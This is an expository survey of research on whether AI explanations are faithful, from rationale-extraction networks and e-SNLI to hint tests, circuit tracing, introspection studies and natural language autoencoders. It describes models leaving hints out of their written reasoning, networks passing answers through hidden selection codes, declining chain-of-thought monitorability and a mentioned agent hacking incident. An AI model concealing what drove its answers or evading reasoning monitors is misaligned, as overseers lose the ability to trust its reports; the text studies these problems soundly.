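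In *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), 60 people played *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The game paused after each move so that players could explain it aloud, which produced more than 2,000 explanations. The researchers trained one network on the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and another on the whole board. The first produced short remarks about nearby cars, and the second produced more about planning ahead.

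In a comparison of the two styles, 48 people had more confidence in an AI that used the second and 15 in one that used the first. Ehsan and colleagues had found that an AI can learn to play the game well from a limited window around the frog. An AI trained that way could not have based its moves on the rest of the board, so the style people preferred had more access to information that the AI never had. The moves in these user studies also came from human players, so there were no AI decisions to explain. The results are good evidence of which explanations people like, but they provide no evidence about faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding other methods when users need a more accurate account.

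### Predicting only from the stated reason

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a system that selects the justification for a prediction before making it. One network, the generator, takes a whole beer review as input and selects some of its words. A second network, the encoder, receives only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating. For a review that gave a beer five stars for its look, a suitable selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

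Nobody tells the generator which words to select. The two networks learn together by minimising

(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × Σ zₜ + λ₂ × Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where zₜ is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second keeps the selection short, and the third charges for every switch between selecting and skipping, which favours whole phrases. Lei and colleagues usually set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A six-word phrase in the middle of a review then costs 6λ₁ for the words and 4λ₁ for two switches, or 10λ₁ altogether. Six separate words would need twelve switches and cost 30λ₁.

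The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked the aspect of the beer that each sentence described. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of words chosen by their attention weights. The figures were 95.1% and 88.4% for smell, and 80.2% and 65.3% for palate. The researchers had first selected reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less closely related, because a beer that looks good usually gets high marks for everything else too.

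In this design, the encoder receives only the selected words, so changing the other words cannot affect the prediction as long as the selection stays the same. Systems that write their justifications as sentences cannot offer this guarantee. However, the generator reads the whole review, so the other words can still affect which words it selects.

The generator can use its choice of words to signal the answer to the encoder. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example. The generator works out whether a review is positive or negative, then selects only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The encoder learns this code and always predicts correctly from a single word, which might be "the". That word is short and sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the review is positive or negative.

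A lender could end up with the same problem. Suppose a generator predicts the decision from the whole application, then passes on only the applicant's debt if the prediction is refusal and only their time in the job if it is approval. The encoder can then decide without using either figure, by refusing whenever it receives a debt, however small. The lender could accurately tell a refused applicant that the encoder had received only the debt, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that the amount they owed had led to the refusal.

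*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a generator can encode the answer by selecting at most one feature. It could therefore signal any of 100 answers by the position of the one word it selects from a 100-word review. Limiting the number of selected features doesn't prevent this and may even encourage it.

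*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also found signs of such codes in trained models. As a remedy, it adds a third network that predicts the answer from the words left over. Training rewards the generator when this network fails, which pushes it to select the informative words. The table gives results for sentences about the appearance of beer, with about eight words selected from each. "Informed" generators also receive the answer that an ordinary classifier predicts from the full text.

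| Generator | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same with a third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Informed | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Informed with a third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The second column shows that the informed generator left out nearly all the useful words. The first column doesn't show this, because the eight words it selected predict the answer as well as the full text does (87.1%). In one review, it selected ". looks", "no" and "no". The third network largely fixed this with a small loss of accuracy, but the leftover words still predict the answer 73.6% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

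Highlighted words can mislead readers even when the encoder really did use them. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people interpret a model's highlights as they would a person's, and so assume that the evidence was selected before the decision was made. But a generator can arrive at a prediction first and then select words that convey it to the encoder.

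### Written reasons and contradictory ones

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried both orders, with the written explanation before or after the prediction. They used about 570,000 pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers explained the labels. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The explanation for the contradiction is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

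One model predicted the label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its accuracy was 83.96%, almost the same as the 84.01% for the same model without explanations. However, when the researchers checked the explanations by hand in cases where the label was right, only 34.68% were correct. An automatic measure of similarity did not reflect these errors, since the model's explanations scored 22.40 against people's, about the same as people's explanations scored against each other (22.51).

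Another model wrote the explanation first, and a separate network predicted the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell slightly, to 81.71%, but 64.27% of the explanations were correct. The label depends on the stated reason, as in Lei and colleagues' design, and the same loophole lets a faulty explanation produce the right label through its wording. The separate network could recover the label from 96.83% of the human explanations without seeing the original sentences, largely because each label has its own stock phrases. "Just because X doesn't mean Y", for example, usually goes with "neither", whatever X and Y are. The gap between 81.71% and 64.27% suggests that faulty explanations often led to the right label this way.

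*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a way to test whether explanations help someone predict a model's answers, while allowing for the fact that some explanations give away the answer on their own. It measures the improvement in predictions separately for explanations that do this and those that don't, then averages the two figures. If predictions improve by 30 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, the score is 16, even if nearly all the explanations belong to the first. The paper does not treat giving away the answer as a fault in itself, since good reasons often give it away.

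In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues searched for contradictions in the model that generates its explanation before its prediction. They took one of its explanations, wrote a statement that conflicted with it, and trained another network to generate an input that might produce that statement. They then ran the original model on the new input. For one pair of sentences it generated "Snowboarding is done outside", and for another, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

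Starting from 9,824 test examples, the researchers found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. They estimated that 82% of these, or about 443, came from realistic inputs, a success rate of roughly 4.5%. The search counted only exact matches to the conflicting statements, so it probably missed some contradictions. But the researchers found none when they looked through examples by hand, so ordinary users might seldom see one.

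Two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful. Suppose a system answers two questions about the same photograph, and gives the reason "there is a dog" for one answer and "there is no dog" for the other. It may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. In that case both explanations are faithful, and the fault is in the decision process. Camburu and colleagues conclude only that there must be a fault in the explanations, the decision process, or both.

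### The case for justifications

A justification is still useful if someone can check it against the world. A birdwatcher who reads that a bird is a cardinal "because it is red" can look at the bird. If it is red, with a cardinal's crest and black face, the birdwatcher has good reason to believe the answer, even if the classifier based it on a feeder in the picture. If the bird is brown, the birdwatcher has reason to doubt the answer. A faithful report that the classifier had responded to the feeder would also raise doubts, but it wouldn't help anyone identify the bird.

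Software can do part of the checking. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) divides a bird explanation into phrases such as "red eye" and uses a separate model to check whether each one matches something in the image. This can catch colours like those that appeared when Hendricks and colleagues supplied the wrong species. It cannot detect the feeder problem, because the cardinal in that example really is red.

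Justifications are easiest to check when the evidence is visible. A passenger can see whether the light is red, but a refused loan applicant may have no way to find out whether people with similar debts usually repay. Even a true justification does little to help people anticipate the next mistake. The feeder classifier will call a sparrow at the feeder a cardinal, and no one could have predicted this error from its earlier, accurate sentences about red birds.

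Justifications may also improve training, though the evidence is mixed. Learning to write reasons gave Park and colleagues' system better maps. Camburu and colleagues report that explanations helped a network learn more useful general representations of sentences, but didn't make its labels more accurate. Explanations are at least harder than labels to get right by a shortcut. A network that received only the second sentence of each pair used telltale words to get 66 of 100 labels right, but it got fewer than 7 of 100 explanations right. A developer could therefore treat bad explanations as a warning that a network has learned a shortcut.

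### After general language models

Researchers soon rebuilt these systems on language models pretrained on large amounts of text, as *NILE* (2020) did for the e-SNLI sentence pairs. The datasets have outlasted the original designs. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls e-SNLI the first significant step towards explaining this kind of reasoning, but finds automatic scoring of its explanations so unreliable that researchers compare 50 to 100 of them by hand instead. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes several successors to Kim and colleagues' driving data, including one that marks the objects that influence each decision.

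A general language model can produce the answer and the reason as a single text, without a separate sentence writer. If the reason comes second, the model works much like the bird writer, which received the species and had to produce a sentence about it. If the reason comes first, the arrangement resembles Camburu and colleagues' second model, but lacks its main safeguard, which was that the label network received only the explanation. A language model still has the original question in its input when it writes the answer, so the answer need not depend on the reason.

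## Asking a language model why it answered as it did

Suppose the lender replaces its small network with a general language model, which reads each application as text and answers "approve" or "refuse". The lender can now get reasons by having the model write out its reasoning before it answers, or by asking it for an explanation afterward.

Reasoning can change a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer. An explanation written afterwards may still be right, but only if the model can draw on what happened inside it earlier or work out what a model like itself would have relied on.

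Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and recorded whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the answer's dependence on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, the model probably didn't need that reasoning. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some effect, but it may still leave out something that mattered just as much.

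### Hints that go unmentioned

To find such omissions, researchers add text to the prompt that might change the model's answer. Suppose the lender's model approves an application. The lender then adds one line, "The branch manager thinks this should be a refusal", and the model refuses. Nothing else has changed, so the refusal depended on that line. If the model's reasoning covers only the applicant's debt, it has left out the line that changed the decision.

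Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and others contained an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Both kinds of hint systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the hints.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which might have made the reasoning more complete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. When a hint had changed the answer,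 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate completeness. When further reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using the same six kinds of hint, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint: models acknowledged a user's opinion 53.9% of the time and an earlier answer of their own 35.5% of the time.

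These rates are imprecise because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, though a gap between 40% and 90% is surely real.

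Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in what they show the user. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the final answer gets a much less complete account.

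A hint test checks for one influence, which the researchers chose because it is easy to name. A model might report every hint and still not mention that an applicant's postcode or writing style had counted against them. The result can also depend mostly on which hints are used. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

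### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

In the hint experiments, researchers infer an omission from the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation with the computation itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the internal activity that led to its answer, 95.

The model had used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

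The explanation justifies the answer well, since anyone who follows the steps will get 95 and see why it is right, but it misdescribes how the model computed the answer. Changing the two numbers would not have exposed the error, since both methods give the same sums. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The lender's letter-writer, which learned from old letters, had the same problem.

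Reasoning that comes first can be wrong in this way too. In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and multiply the result by 5. The user said the answer was probably 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and the researchers traced this figure to the user's suggestion. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal activity matched the steps it wrote.

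These are single cases from an older model. The tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. These cases show that a convincing account of a calculation can be false, but not how often this happens.

### Where models stand in 2026

Models released in 2026 still change some of their answers to match a hint, so researchers can keep using the test. But several developers now release only a summary of the reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the model wrote.

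Developers have begun to report a different problem, a decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but describes the model's reasoning as still legible and informative.

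Written reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful for monitoring. OpenAI believes that reading its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the agents in a hacking incident involving the company Hugging Face, if the monitoring system had been running. Written reasoning deserves more trust on hard tasks than on easy ones, because a model that can't do a task without writing out intermediate steps has to include some of the real steps in the text. This reason gets weaker as models become able to do more without writing, and OpenAI reports that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do with no written reasoning has greatly expanded.

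Davies and Bearman list five things that developers should measure, including whether a model's reasoning matches its computation. Each of the five has been reported by at least one developer, but no developer has reported them all. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat, so nobody can yet rank current models by how faithful their reasoning is.

### Why older tests fit badly

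The obvious way to test an explanation is to change what it cites. If a model labels a film review negative "because of the word dreadful", a researcher can delete the word and run the model again. In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests don't suit a language model's explanations of its own answers. They argue that none of the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg found behind tests of faithfulness holds for language models.

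The first assumption links identical predictions to identical reasoning. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, so a single run proves little.

Another assumption is that a model that makes similar predictions on similar inputs uses similar reasoning, but language models can react to changes that no person would notice. Removing a comma may change the answer. Asking for an explanation may also change it, so a researcher who asks for reasons may be studying a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

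The remaining assumption is that parts of the input contribute independently, so that deleting an important part should change the prediction. Language models often still label a review as negative after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. They may be relying on what they learned in training, or guessing. They may also refuse to answer because the damaged text is strange.

Better experiments can address the first two objections. Researchers can run each prompt many times and compare deleting "dreadful" with deleting an irrelevant word. Hint experiments need a similar comparison, since adding any line may change a few answers regardless of its content. The last objection is harder to meet, but Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that an unchanged answer can count as evidence against an explanation. If the model gives the same verdict without the word it cited, the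 word wasn't necessary, though it may still have contributed, as when a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful".

They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produces its answers, so its explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. That is too strong as a general claim, because when researchers replaced Claude's internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, its report changed to match. Experiments are needed to find out how far such access extends.

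### A reset button that resets nothing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, proposes a different kind of test, which changes the framing of a task but not the task itself. An accurate report about the task should stay the same.

Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. With each action, they had to rate their own state from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). Szeider takes no position on whether the models feel anything and treats the ratings purely as outputs. In some runs, the models could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning them to a neutral baseline. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In other runs, they had a tool that only reported that the system was working. No model completed the task in any of the 200 runs.

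The table shows how much the rating changed, on average, between a tool use and the next action. In the middle column, the tool had the soothing description but returned a plainer message.

| Model | Reset tool | Soothing description only | Neutral tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.57 |

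The ratings fell after the models used a tool that had changed nothing about the task, and the tool's description alone was enough to lower them. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the reset tool and the neutral one could easily be due to chance. Its ratings were already low, at about 2, so they had little room to fall.

Szeider then told the models to ignore the tool's language and report only on their progress. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after using the reset tool, and Opus stopped using it.

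Szeider leaves two interpretations open. The models may have written whatever fitted the story of a reset. Or the description may have changed something inside them, which they then reported correctly, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because Szeider didn't examine the models' internal activity. Either way, the ratings were a bad guide to how the task was going.

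A report that stays the same can still be wrong, since a model that always answered "4" would pass the test. The reports also described a state, and the software demanded them with every action, whereas the refused applicant wants reasons for a decision. The same method could test statements of confidence, which developers do rely on. Szeider suggests showing a model a meaningless "calibration complete" message and checking whether its stated confidence rises.

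### Teaching a model preferences it was never told

If self-explanations are unreliable by default, training might improve them. To test this, researchers need to know what drives the model's choices, and they need to rule out lucky guesses. A model that claims to prefer flats with high ceilings may choose such flats, but it could have made the claim only because most people like high ceilings.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a flat. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character chose the option with the higher total

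Σ ωᵢ × xᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight for attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Suppose a character gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and the other attributes are equal. A flat with values of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 60 − 20 = 40. One with values of 0.25 and 0 scores 20, so the character takes the first.

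The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. The training examples showed which option each character chose but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see those choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute.

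The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, it was only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Still, GPT-4o's reports account for less than a third of the variation in its weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences the models had before the experiment. This matters in practice because people don't need a model to report weights they chose for it. The researchers take no position on whether the models were introspecting.

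### Accurate reports and shared machinery

A report can be accurate but ungrounded, meaning that something other than the decision process produced it. GPT-4o's weights are secret, so Plunkett and colleagues couldn't examine its internal workings. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They trained an adapter (a small set of weights added to the original model) on examples of choices only.

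The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. The table shows two points in its training.

| Training step | Choices match the character's weights | Reports match the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation in the last column "faithfulness", but it measures only the self-report's accuracy, not whether it is grounded.

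Model size seems to matter, since smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately. Two of them gave reports somewhat opposite to their choices, and nobody has explained why. The delay before the reports improved may not be general either, since a Gemma model of similar size learned to report accurately without it. When the 32-billion-weight model could write out its reasoning before reporting, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training.

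To see what had changed between the two points, the researchers removed the adapter's weights layer by layer. In the later version, the information about preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the network. Perhaps the model can only put information into words if it is available before the layers that produce the words. They tested this on a 14-billion-weight model that had failed to report accurately. They trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced the preferences into the early part of the network, and its reports became much better.

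They then asked whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the adapter. For each task, they scored every component with a version of integrated gradients, which here measures the importance of internal parts instead of inputs. That gives two lists of scores, a for choosing and b for reporting, and the similarity between them is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the scores are (3, 1, 0) for choosing and (3, 0, 1) for reporting, the similarity is 9/10, because both tasks rely mainly on the same component. If the scores for reporting are instead (0, 1, 3), the similarity is 1/10.

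Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for those with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because the researchers changed the network and observed the effect.

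So some of these reports are probably grounded as well as accurate. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. The researchers also built every accurate model on the later version of the adapter and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the later version's longer training. They acknowledge that an accurate model with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by an unrelated process.

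### Explanations that keep up with the model

The letter-writer that learned from the lender's tests was separate from the network that made the decisions. When one model does both, learning to explain its decisions may also change how it makes them. Its explanations would then describe how it made decisions when it was tested, before it learned to explain them.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and asked it questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The correct replies came from running the original model with and without the hint. Training then minimised

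(error in the explanations) + λ × (change in the model's ordinary answers)

so that the model learned to explain while its other behaviour stayed close to the original.

The trained model's behaviour still drifted a little. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. A model that had merely memorised its training data would reply that removing the hint would change its answer. In cases where behaviour had drifted, the trained model's reply matched its own current behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on judgements of people's conduct, and 63% on decisions about whether to refuse a request. When λ was zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

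The researchers also tested whether the answer and the explanation relied on the same parts of the network. They copied activations from one question into another and measured how much this changed each of them. Across locations in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained with λ at zero.

The model could also explain behaviour that it had learned without explanations. After Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions, it correctly described its behaviour on them 90.5% of the time. A lender that keeps updating its model might therefore not need to collect new explanations after every update.

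It is less clear when the effect occurs. In one experiment, the training explanations had to agree with the model's current behaviour about 70% of the time for the effect to occur. Yet it persisted when the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with the original Qwen on only 53% of cases, although overall accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Each model also learned about only one kind of influence, so a model trained to report on hints has not learned to report on postcodes. These explanations, like the reported weights, state what a decision depended on rather than how the model reached it, so they wouldn't have corrected Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

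### Does a model know itself better than an observer could?

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching how much they eat. Philosophers call this privileged access. A language model would have it if it could report something about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not work out.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

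Siyuan Song and colleagues disputed this in 2025. They compared models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. In their view, a model predicts itself well because it resembles itself, and a close enough copy would predict it just as well.

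Song and colleagues made a similar point about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Another group had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues showed that the model was judging the style of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model could estimate the temperature equally well from the same text.

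Part of the dispute is about how strict the test should be. Binder and colleagues compared a model with one particular alternative. Song and colleagues want it to beat any method that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports more cases that fail this stricter test. In the experiments it examines, a simple formula applied to the input text performed as well as the model's report about itself, so the report need not have drawn on anything inside the model.

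*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, takes the reasonable middle position that models predict their own behavior better than other models can because they have their own learned concepts to work with. But this doesn't show that they observe their own processing. A model asked what it would do can start doing it and report the result, which gives a correct prediction without any insight into why.

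Newer results support both sides. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer built into a model and trained to answer checkable questions about that model's behaviour. The observer outperformed external models trained on the same data, but the researchers can't tell whether it reads internal states or has just learned to predict the behaviour better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

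An accurate list of what a refusal depended on is equally useful to the applicant whether it comes from the model or from an outsider who studied the model. Privileged access matters more when outsiders have nothing to study, because the behaviour is very rare or the question concerns something that never appears in the output.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion weights could report changes to their own internal activity. Ferrara altered a model's activity during some runs while it worked on a problem, left it unaltered in others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. No model did better than chance. Averaged over 11,216 pairs of runs, the probability that a report distinguished a real alteration from a sham was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5.

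In the eight models that Ferrara tested, evidence of the alteration reached the final layers and could be read there from outside, but the models didn't report it. In two of them, a simple formula fitted to the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and at the last layer before the answer it made no errors on new cases. In one Qwen model, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the stated confidence dropped somewhat after a real alteration. A model that Ferrara trained for this task got all 200 test runs right. Larger models may do better without such training, as the 32-billion-weight Qwen did with its preferences.

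## Translating a network's internal activity into words

In Ferrara's experiment, a simple formula could detect an alteration in a model's activations that the model failed to report. Researchers who want to know how a network reached a decision can therefore examine its internal activity instead of relying on its self-reports. They can also intervene by changing that activity and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Such interventions can reveal differences that no change to the input would.

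The two versions of the loan network, for example, agree on every possible input but respond differently when hidden units are forced to 0. For an applicant who has a new job, lives outside the district and has no debt, both networks give an estimate of 0.12. In the original network, both hidden units are already 0, so forcing them to 0 changes nothing. In the other version, the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) is on and cancels the penalty for a new job. Forcing it to 0 raises the total from −2 to 1 and the estimate to 0.73.

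### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised the whole sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

The researchers used a replacement model, which imitates Claude with 30 million artificial units that are easier to label than Claude's neurons. They labelled each relevant unit by looking at the passages that activated it, and put units with related labels into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then drew a diagram of how the groups influenced one another. The diagram suggested that Claude used two routes at once, one through Texas and one directly from Dallas to Austin.

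The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the units for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California group, Claude answered "Sacramento".

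This is good evidence about the computation, because the explanation predicted a particular answer and could have been wrong. But getting it takes a lot of work, because people have to label and group the units for each new prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The method also relies on its substitute. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes training this substitute to approximate part of the original network. Because the approximation is imperfect, the researchers fill the gaps with correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists studying one organism to learn about another, which works only if the two are alike in the relevant way. They still treat the Texas case as the best available standard, because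 "Sacramento" came from Claude, not the substitute. Lindsey and colleagues likewise give the most weight to the model's final answers, because their procedure guarantees some of the internal effects in advance.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces most of this labour with a description in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from copies of the model they want to study, which they call the target. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

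1. The target reads a passage, and the software records its activation h at one layer and one token, scaled to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction containing a placeholder word. The software substitutes the activation for the numbers that normally represent that word, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
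4. The software computes the squared distance between h and ĥ. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

The score for the whole system is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A system that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Guessing the average, (0.5, 0.5), would give a squared error of 0.5 each time, so the score is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

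Plain copies of the target model are a poor starting point for the verbalizer and reconstructor. A language model has not been trained to take an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. In some early runs, the text stayed garbled even though the score rose. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

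The warm start typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, while a penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had already learned. The system begins by imitating another model's guesses, much as the lender's letter-writer imitated loan officers. Only the later training uses a target from inside the network.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor might end up sharing a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only a little, so the reconstructor was relying mainly on the words' ordinary meanings.

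### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The 2025 study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes settles on a rhyme before it starts the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited one of its examples with Claude Opus 4.6. The first line of the couplet is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit.

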